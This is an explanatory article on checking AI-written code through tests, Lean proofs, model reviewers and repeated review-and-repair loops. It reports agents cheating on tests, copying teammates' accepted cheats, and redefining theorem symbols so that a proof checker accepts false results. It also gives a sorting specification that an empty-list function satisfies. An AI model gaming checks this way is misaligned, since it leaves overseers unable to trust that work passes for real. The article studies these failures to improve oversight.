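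Cheating makes rejection sampling less effective. If it let half instead of a tenth of the 700 wrong programs in the earlier example pass, the developer would keep 350 wrong programs along with the 285 correct ones. Only 45% of the training data would be correct, and many of the wrong programs would train the model to cheat in the same way. The low rates at the top of the table show that frequent cheating is avoidable in current agents, which is important for the improvement argument. A developer who trains on the output of a model near the bottom of the table needs much stronger checks.

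### Proof as a gate

A formal proof leaves far less room for tricks. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can state a theorem and write its proof in full detail. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, it accepts no invalid proof, so *ψ* in the breakdown formula is zero and *B* is 1. Any model that sometimes finds a valid proof can then produce clean training data, however often it fails.

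For example, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated its results entirely in Lean. Lean also played a major role in Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work on the problem.

A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every step, whether a proof has a hundred lines or several million. This is a great advantage when models write faster than people can read, but it also means that a proof can pass even if nobody can understand or reuse the result. Similarly, a proof that software is correct wouldn't show whether it is fast or easy to maintain, unless someone had stated and proved a property about speed or maintainability.

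### When the specification is wrong

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to read the statement to check that it expresses what people meant, but this is much less work than reading the proof. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The statement is in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and mathematicians can examine its wording without reading any proof.

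Software rarely comes with such a well-established statement. Here is a sorting function in Lean, with a proof that its output is always in order:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A model rewarded for proving that its code meets the specification could find the empty-list shortcut just as it finds gaps in a test suite, so reward hacking can persist even with a perfect proof checker.

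Such mistakes occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine. The possible defects included trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove. Having a model write the specification adds another source of error. In one system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, 15.5% of the accepted answers were wrong despite their proofs.

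### Proofs about ordinary software

A few projects have applied proof to software in production. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. The engineers write an executable model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only testing links the model to the production code, so a bug that the tests never trigger could still reach customers.

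Aeneas, another project on the site, narrows that gap by working from programs written in Rust. Because Rust's compiler already controls how a program uses memory, Aeneas can often leave memory out of the proof, which removes one of the most laborious parts of verification. Work on tools for larger programs is recent. SymM, a framework for high-performance software verification, was started in December 2025, according to Lean's list of milestones.

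Cedar suits this treatment because its job can be described exactly. Given a set of rules and a request, it must allow or refuse the request. Parts of ordinary applications can also be described exactly. A useful specification for the web shop's order function could be that whenever it returns "saved", the database contains the order. The version that swallows exceptions violates this specification if the specification allows for database failures. No comparable specification exists for whether the checkout page is easy to use or whether the next programmer will understand its code.

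## Whether one model can catch another model's mistakes

Tests and proofs cover only what somebody has specified. Projects rely on reviewers to read the code for other faults, and the reviewer is increasingly another model. Its usefulness depends on how many faults it catches, how often it objects to sound code, and whether it misses the same faults as the writer and the other reviewers.

### What an extra reviewer is worth

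A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty changes it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound changes it flags. Two reviewers' misses are independent if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. The chance that several independent reviewers all miss a fault is the product of their individual chances of missing it.

Suppose that three model reviewers each miss 30% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the faults are invisible to all of them, perhaps because none of the models knows that a certain payment service charges the customer twice when a program repeats a request. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so the share *m* that it misses among the visible faults must satisfy

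0.2 + 0.8*m* = 0.3, which gives *m* = 0.125.

About 20% of the faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³) now get past all three reviewers. A hundred such reviewers would still miss about 20%. Each reviewer has the same detection rate in both cases, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

False alarms, meanwhile, increase with each added reviewer. The table shows average results for 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty, in a project that merges a change only if every reviewer approves it. Each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, independently of the others.

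| Reviewers | Faulty changes merged, independent misses | Faulty changes merged, shared blind spot | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Two | 18 | 42.5 | 152 |
| Three | 5.4 | 40.3 | 217 |

With the shared blind spot, the third reviewer catches about two more faults and rejects 65 more sound changes. It rejects 10% of the sound changes that reach it but only 5% of the faulty ones, so it raises the faulty share of merged changes from 6.2% to 6.5%.

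### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers estimated the method's reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

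Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

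About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer covered only one of these cases. The specification was clear on this, so Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor grasp of the geometry. Differences in background did little to prevent shared faults. The shared faults they had analysed all occurred at both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

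One proposed explanation is that compilers and tests tend to remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the ones that programs share. If so, model reviewers face a similar difficulty because they usually see code that has already passed its tests.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment, using 23 models in five agent systems to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

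Most of the faulty programs mishandled two similar conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in agents from several companies. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs in which both had failures. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems, so switching to another company's agent helped only a little.

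Majority voting among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests across all possible groups. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

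A single disagreement is enough to prompt a closer look, so a reviewer doesn't need a majority. If any of the 21 programs with failures is paired with another version at random, there is a 57% chance that the other version has none. Comparing their outputs would then expose every failing input, although somebody would still have to work out which program was right.

### Errors that language models share

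The launch program is a single task with difficult geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they would share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures by chance. For two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, that is 1.2 shared failures. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, 72% did.

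Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered, even when it asked for an unconventional solution, so changing the instructions may do little to make a model's mistakes differ from one program to the next.

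Models' errors also overlap heavily outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

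Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

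If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, *κ* would be 0.5. The version Goel and colleagues use also includes the probability each model assigns to each wrong answer.

In the code study, by contrast, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The failures of programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped much less than those of programs by two weaker models. Both findings could be right, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, some of which may be there to mislead, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. The code result is more relevant to review, but it rests on only twelve models, most of them well behind the current ones. Programs from the same strong model also still failed together, especially on edge cases, so the result doesn't reassure a developer who uses one model for everything.

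All these studies measure mistakes in producing an answer. A model that would swallow an exception in its own code may still flag one in a pull request, so the figures may overstate how often models would miss such mistakes in review. Goel and colleagues come closer to testing review by having nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

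When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same one. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. In code review, this second effect would produce false alarms when a weaker model reviews a stronger model's work.

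### Preference for familiar code

A model might also be too lenient towards its own work. This is hard to measure, because a model that writes better code than its rivals should rate its own code higher. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for confusing leniency with this justified preference.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) separates a model's preference for its own code from a preference for a coding style by having an uninvolved model judge the same pairs of short Python programs. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, a description at the start of a function, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. It also did so 76% of the time when comparing code by Gemini and DeepSeek. If Claude tends to document its own code, this preference for documentation could look like self-preference. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other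 model's program in every pairing. After the experimenters normalised the programs' surface style, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own code.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that two Code Llama models favoured code summaries written by the smaller of the two, but attributes this to the models' inability to judge summaries at all.

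A reviewer's preference for documented code causes problems whoever wrote the code, because an agent can add a tidy docstring to a faulty function as easily as to a sound one. A reviewer might judge the web shop's order function more favorably if it began with the false line "Safely saves the order". Hiding the author's identity wouldn't remove this bias. Removing the comments might, but the reviewer would then know less about what the code is meant to do.

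Errors in writing and reviewing code can be more closely linked when a model reviews code for its own training. In the clearest case Song and colleagues describe, the model's acceptance scores for its own code rose while the code became less correct.

### Reviews of real pull requests

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measures how much models catch when they review actual code changes. It draws on 350 merged pull requests with substantial comments from human reviewers. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100, and another model checked which of the human reviewers' points they had raised. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models each found between 21% and 31% of these points. Even if their misses were independent, three reviewers that each found 31% would together miss about a third of the points.

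The judge also classed 19% to 42% of the models' comments as fabricated, meaning they made false claims or referred to code that wasn't there. It had a separate category for correct observations that no human had made. The fabricated share is a percentage of comments, not of sound changes, so it isn't a false alarm rate in the earlier sense. A developer still has to read and dismiss each fabricated comment.

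More context made the reviews worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score, which combines detection with several other measures, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 when Kumar added only about 500 tokens of surrounding code and test outlines. Kumar concludes that the models had trouble telling changed lines from unchanged ones.

These scores are a poor guide to what the best reviewers can do now. The newest model in the comparison dates from early 2026, and several are much older. Each model received a fixed text and was told to aim for four to six issues, which limits its score on a change with many problems and encourages it to make up problems on a change with few. The models also couldn't open other files or run the tests, which a coding agent would do.

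The benchmark also treats the human comments as the complete set of issues, so the original reviewers score 100% by definition. Kumar suggests that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of these issues, which would put the models 20 to 40 percentage points behind. That range is an assumption based on older literature, and the study has no human baseline. Human reviewers do disagree with one another, as the maintainers in METR's study did over patches that their own projects had merged. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changes with known faults and count both misses and false alarms.

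False alarms deserve as much attention as missed mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements, rejecting code that does. Developers who learn to ignore these objections will also ignore some that are right.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Approving a faulty change can lead to more faults, because other agents read the approved code. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

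In each problem, one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The rules prohibited code aimed at particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rules. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated. This experiment was a worst case, because the visible tests rejected every correct solution and accepted the cheats.

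Some models cheated far more often than others. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for the related model gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid tested why agents copy the cheat by keeping it the same and changing what the record said about it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the cheating rate from 96% to 68%, so agents treat acceptance partly as permission. But the record also shows them a method that works, while every honest attempt they can see has failed, and they still know that method after reading that it was rejected.

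In the clearest demonstration, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic label. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Rejecting the code did not stop it from influencing workers that could read it. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would.

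Warnings helped most when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a message from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. The cheating spread only on the problem where agents could see it, which is less alarming than a lasting change in behaviour. The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because an honest agent could never pass.

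The same mechanism appeared at Google DeepMind, where a proof checker decided which proofs were accepted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The checker accepted the result, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

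Agents may be less likely to copy faults from an ordinary repository. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. This is a small test of one agent, and Vaid's results suggest that Anthropic's models may be unusually resistant to copying hacks.

### When a second model adds information

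A second reviewer improves the merged code only if it is more likely to flag a fault that everyone else missed than to flag a sound change. That depends on what caused the fault.

Some faults come from the situation in which an agent writes code. It may cheat because the tests reward it, or carry a mistaken assumption through a long conversation. A fresh instance of the same model has the same training but not that history. Vaid's agents carried cheating over to a new problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The cheating rate was then 39%, compared with 32% where the first agent had seen no cheat. The reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats was also a separate instance of the workers' model, and it had no task of its own to finish. That count covers only cheats, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer rejected honest work.

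Other faults come from something the model doesn't know or has learned wrongly, and a fresh instance will have the same gap. A different model can help if it has the right knowledge on that point, even if it isn't better overall. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had been tuned for the task, and the stronger models gained most where the two had made different mistakes. But models from different companies may still share the same gaps, as did the agents that computed the same wrong circle.

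Running the code can supply information that neither model has. Two models may both rate a web shop's order function as safe, but if the reviewer disconnects the database and calls the function, it may get back "saved" when nothing was saved. The reviewer still has to come up with that test and work out what the function should do without a database. Running the code therefore helps most with possible faults that the reviewer has identified but can't confirm or rule out by reading, and least with those it hasn't identified.

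A team can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting 100 known faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. When each misses 30, both would miss about 9 of the same faults if their errors were independent, and about 21 if they shared the blind spot in the opening example. The planted faults need to resemble the ones models make, because reviewers may miss different obvious slips but the same subtle errors that reach production.

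## Repeated rounds of review and repair

One round of review and repair rarely removes every fault, so the loop can run many times before anyone merges a change. More rounds give the reviewer more chances to catch faults, but each repair can introduce new ones.

### A simple model of the defect count

A short calculation shows what matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *D* be the number of defects in a codebase at the start of a round. Review finds a share *d* of them, and the writer repairs each one that review finds. Each repair adds *b* new defects on average, and new work adds another *n*. The next round then starts with

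*D*(next) = *D* − *dD* + *bdD* + *n* = *D*(1 − *d*(1 − *b*)) + *n*.

If *b* is below 1, the count settles where the defects removed equal the defects added:

*D*\* = *n* / (*d*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose each round of review repairs half of the existing defects (*d* = 0.5), each repair introduces an average of 0.2 new defects (*b* = 0.2), and new work adds 10 defects per round (*n* = 10). The number of defects then settles at 25, whatever its starting value. At that level, each round repairs 12.5 defects, while the repairs add 2.5 and new work adds 10. Raising *d* to 0.8 would lower the level to about 16. Review can't bring the number to zero as long as new work keeps adding defects.

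If *b* is above 1, each repair adds more defects than it removes, and the number of defects grows without limit. Better detection then speeds up this growth because it leads to more repairs.

The table follows a codebase that starts with 50 defects. Except where a row says otherwise, it uses the values above.

| Case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values above | 40 | 34 | 27 | 25 | 25 |
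| No new work (*n* = 0) | 30 | 18 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No review (*d* = 0) | 60 | 70 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Harmful repairs (*b* = 1.2) | 65 | 82 | 142 | 289 | 909 |
| Reviewers never see a fifth of the defects in new work | 40 | 35 | 32 | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, the reviewers share a blind spot. None of them can see two of the ten new defects in each round, so these accumulate by two a round indefinitely. The total still falls until round four because the reviewers are working through the visible defects, so a team that judged the process by its first few rounds would conclude that it was working.

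Errors can therefore build up even when most repairs are good, if review misses almost all defects or every defect of one kind. In practice, *d*, *b* and *n* also change from round to round. Experiments in which models repeatedly revise the same code give a rough idea of how they change.

### Rewriting without a check

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs that had passed several static analysers and an expert review. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, rewrite each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction: to make the code faster, add features, improve security or simply make the code better. There was no human intervention or testing between rewrites.

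Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Across all severity levels, the average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

The original programs had no known vulnerabilities to repair, so the experiment mainly measures *n*, the defects that come with any edit. Over ten rounds, requests for features produced 158 distinct vulnerabilities (about 16 per program), requests for speed produced 124, vague requests produced 67, and requests for security produced 38 (about 4 per program).

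Even when the instruction was to improve security, only 27% of rounds did so, and most of those were among the first three. In later rounds the model often added needless layers of encryption or validation, or replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own. Vague requests could also remove existing protections. One database function began with placeholders in its queries. By the second round the model had "simplified" them away, and by the fourth it was building queries by joining strings.

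In Shukla and colleagues' data, the average count rose by 2.6 between the early and middle rounds and by only 1.5 between the middle and late ones. They describe this growth as accelerating, but the count seems to be slowly levelling off. Ten rounds are too few to show where it would settle.

Correctness can decline in the same way. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve 542 short Python problems and then carry out nine requests on each solution. Three requests concerned appearance (such as removing comments), three structure (such as avoiding deeply nested conditions), and three logic (such as avoiding recursion). None was supposed to change what the program did, so the original tests still applied. The models received no test results along the way.

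The share of programs that passed their tests fell for every model. Across models and benchmarks, the relative loss ranged from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 lost 20% on one set of problems and 27% on the other. These losses built up in fairly small steps. A net loss of 2.5% a round produces a 20% loss over nine rounds, and the 69.2% loss corresponds to about 12% a round.

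The models mostly kept following the instructions, so they broke programs while making the requested changes. Requests to change the logic did the most damage, breaking between 7% and 34% of previously correct programs, depending on the model. If repairing a fault is about as risky as such an edit, *b* is roughly 0.07 to 0.34, or somewhat more if a broken program often contains several new faults. That is well below 1. The programs got worse because, without test results, *d* was close to zero, so almost nothing offset the damage.

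*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports much steeper losses. It tested four models on 50 data-science problems, asking them eleven times to improve their code. The best models did best on their first attempt, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching a 90% pass rate in one condition. Pass rates then often fell to almost zero by the fourth version, while the code kept getting longer. But after the first attempt, each model received only its own latest code and the request to improve it, without the original task, so it could easily drop something the task required. The result is therefore better evidence about agents that lose track of their instructions than about review by agents that still have them.

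All the models in these three experiments are out of date. GPT-5 was the strongest, and OpenAI has since released several better ones. Newer models probably break fewer programs per edit, which would slow the decline but not reverse it, because a loop can't remove faults if it doesn't find any.

### Whether the changes settle down

The model's *n* need not stay constant. If a program reaches a form in which the model finds nothing to change, the model stops editing it and so stops introducing faults.

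Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, tested this on 230 Java files from a collection of textbook algorithms, using GPT-5.1, which has also since been superseded. They gave the model the same instruction five times: "Refactor this code for improved readability." Each request contained only the current version of the file, so the model had no record of its earlier revisions.

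The changes became smaller with each round, as the share of lines that stayed the same rose from 45% in the first round to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. If the number of new faults in a round, *n*, is proportional to the share of lines changed, it falls to about a seventh of its initial value by the fifth round, and the first round adds about half of all the new faults.

A follow-up test suggests that few such faults appeared. Peitek and colleagues ran unit tests on every version of the 154 files that had usable ones, correcting for harmless changes such as renamed methods. The share of tests that passed fell by less than 1% a round. Most failures involved edge cases, such as empty input, and later rounds occasionally fixed a failure.

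This loss is much smaller than GPT-5's in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. A program that fails one of ten tests scores 90% if each test counts separately, but zero if it must pass them all. The tasks also differed. Repeating one request lets the model run out of things to change, whereas nine different requests force a new edit each time, so the code settles down only if the goal stays fixed.

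When the instruction emphasized variable and method names, the model kept renaming them in every round, and renames still affected about 20% of the lines in the later rounds. It sometimes alternated between equally good names. A rule that stops the loop when the code no longer changes would never have ended it, so Peitek and colleagues recommend explicit stopping criteria.

Code can also settle into a form that is stable but worse in some respects. The model removed almost all comments inside the code, including any that explained why it was written that way. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, partly because the model split the code into more methods. A stable program may also still be wrong, because a model won't fix a fault it doesn't detect.

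### Static analysis in the loop

An outside check can raise *d* without relying on the model's own judgement. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for 470 Python tasks and revise each one up to ten times. Two analysers, Bandit for security and Pylint for errors and style, marked problems at the relevant lines. Security flaws had weights of 10 to 30, and all other problems had a weight of 3.

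The loop also had a gate that never let a version that failed its tests replace one that passed them. If both versions passed, or both failed, the loop kept the new one only if the total weight of its problems was no higher than the old one's.

With two problems marked in each round, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 45% to 13%. The share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%, partly because the team included error messages from failed tests in later prompts. The model was GPT-4o, whose unchecked rewrites made secure programs vulnerable in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues. The two experiments used different tasks and starting code, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, but it shows that repeated revision by GPT-4o was not harmful in itself.

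This kind of gate changes the role of *b*, because the loop keeps the old version whenever a repair does more harm than good by the gate's measures. A bad repair then wastes time but adds no defects that the gate can measure. In this experiment, 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the previous version. The gate could reject those unless improvements elsewhere outweighed the new flaws.

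One example in the article shows why the tests matter. A function that counted the rows of a database table inserted the table's name directly into its query, which triggered a warning about SQL injection. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. But the database is SQLite, which accepts placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new query always fails. The function then catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. Bandit does not flag this, but a test that called the function would expose the failure.

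The gains came early, and by the third or fourth round many programs were hard to improve further. By the tenth, the chance that another round would help was below 10%. This pattern fits a mixture of easy and hard problems better than a constant *d*. A constant *d* alone would not produce it, because each round would remove the same share of the remaining problems. If the model can repair 70 of 100 problems and fixes half of the remaining repairable ones in each round, the total falls to 65, 48, 39 and 34 in the first four rounds. The fifth removes only about two more, and the total never falls below 30.

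The analyser reports stubborn problems every time, unlike problems in a blind spot. Either the model can't fix them without failing a test, or there is nothing real to fix. For instance, Pylint flagged the use of `e` as a variable name for an error, a warning that Blyth and colleagues themselves call debatable.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026 to examine how well such results generalise. Of these, 124 concerned loops that feed a tool's output back to the model. The loops reliably reduced the problems their own tool reported, but they preserved correctness mainly when they used tests or a similar score to choose which revisions to accept. Most loops without such a check either lost correctness or did not measure it. One system, AutoSafeCoder, reduced Bandit's warnings while its success rate on HumanEval fell from 90.9% to 87.8%.

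The gate also has to detect the important defects. In the model's terms, a gate that misses them reduces visible defects while invisible ones accumulate. Kadam cites an experiment on repeated refinement in which a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules did not detect when a revision removed protective code. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the analyser CodeQL.

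Few researchers have looked for this kind of damage. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve. About three quarters of the techniques in the review improved their target, but for most of them nobody knows how they affected other aspects of quality.

### Loops compared with fresh samples

A loop with four model calls should do better than a single attempt simply because it uses more computing. To test whether revision itself helps, the loop has to be compared with another method that uses the same number of calls. The obvious choice is best-of-*n*, which generates several separate solutions and keeps the highest-ranked one.

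Kadam made this comparison in the second part of the article, which re-tested ten techniques on four models with up to 16 calls per task. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Opus 5.5 is still one of the leading models, so this is the most current evidence on repeated revision. The best-of-*n* procedure discarded solutions that failed the examples given in the task and ranked the rest by weighted analyser warnings.

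Three of the techniques were loops:

- In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own solution and then revises it.
- In the coder–reviewer pair, the criticism comes from a separate conversation in which the model has the role of reviewer.
- In the analyser loop, the criticism comes from Pylint, Bandit and a third tool, and the loop keeps a revision only if it passes the public examples and has fewer warnings.

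To avoid favouring best-of-*n*, Kadam gave most weight to four measures that best-of-*n*'s ranking rule did not use: code complexity, a judge model's rating, and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks against the program. With four models, this gave 16 comparisons between best-of-*n* and each other technique. At four calls, best-of-*n* matched or beat Self-Refine in 15 of the 16, the analyser loop in 15 and the coder–reviewer pair in 13.

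A single attempt can be a misleading baseline. Self-Refine left between 0.9 and 4.1 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than a single attempt, but between 4.2 and 5.4 more than the best of four attempts.

The analyser loop produced 7.5 to 10.5 fewer of the maintainability warnings it was designed to remove per thousand lines than best-of-four, but the judge model rated its code lower for all four models. The loop had a high *d* for the problems that the analysers report, but the benefit didn't extend to the other measures of maintainability.

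Its effect on correctness is harder to interpret. On HumanEval+, the loop scored 5 to 10 percentage points below a single attempt for three of the four models, even though every accepted revision had to pass the public examples. Checking revisions against only a few examples therefore gives limited protection. But on programming contests held after the models' training, no technique differed measurably from a single attempt. Kadam offers two explanations for the HumanEval+ losses. One is that the models may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, so any revision leads them away from a memorised solution. The other is that models that start at 96% have much more room to get worse than to improve.

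Memorised answers can't easily explain the results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in real repositories, released in July 2026. Opus 5.5 completed 75.2% of the tasks in a single run, compared with 68.5% using Self-Refine and 66.2% using the analyser loop. The three weaker models showed no clear change. Based on the defect count, we would expect revision to hurt a strong model whose first version contains few faults, because there is little to remove and each unnecessary edit can still break something. The coder–reviewer pair reached 76.6%, too close to the single run to count as a difference.

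In a broader comparison, Kadam tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. They included loops, prompts, retrieval, multi-agent systems and special training. On each technique's own main target, only CodeChain, a form of self-refinement, beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error. Of the rest, 22 did worse and 43 were within the margin of error. Chance alone should produce about two wins like this in 66 comparisons, so the result is no evidence that CodeChain is better than best-of-*n*. On their main targets, 51 of the 66 techniques did better than a single attempt.

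These results are a strong reason not to assume that revision adds something special, but they are weaker evidence that revision loops are useless. The loops often stopped early, using on average about 60% of the calls their budgets allowed. The broader comparison also used short, self-contained tasks and a medium-sized model, so its ranking may not hold for agents that work in a large repository.

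Best-of-*n* needs a better check as the number of samples grows, just as revision does with more rounds. Its HumanEval+ score fell on both Gemma models as more samples were drawn. Each extra sample is another chance to draw a wrong program that passes the examples and triggers few warnings, which the ranking rule will then select.

### When to continue, stop or start again

The defect count gives a rule for stopping. Suppose that nobody is adding features, so the only new work is a response to false alarms. In each round the reviewer reports *c* real defects and *f* false ones, the writer acts on all of them, and every edit adds *b* defects on average. The round removes *c* defects and adds *b*(*c* + *f*), so it leaves the code better only if

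*c* > *fb* / (1 − *b*).

With *b* = 0.2, a round is worthwhile if the reviewer reports more than one real defect for every four false alarms. With *b* = 0.5, the reviewer must report more real defects than false alarms. The first rounds usually meet this condition because many defects remain. As the real defects run out, the false alarms continue, and the loop starts to damage sound code.

Planted faults can also provide estimates of *d* and *b*. If one round repairs 50 of 100 planted faults and a thorough test suite then finds 10 new failures, *d* is about 0.5 and *b* is about 0.2, provided that the repairs caused the failures and each failure has a separate cause. The estimate of *b* includes only damage that the tests can detect.

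If a gate keeps the best version so far, another round can't lower the measured score, so the decision to continue depends on whether a further gain would justify running it. Blyth and colleagues' experiment suggests that three or four rounds capture most of the benefit, and Peitek and colleagues found that most changes had ended by about the same point. Both studies used short programs and older models, so three or four rounds is only a reasonable default.

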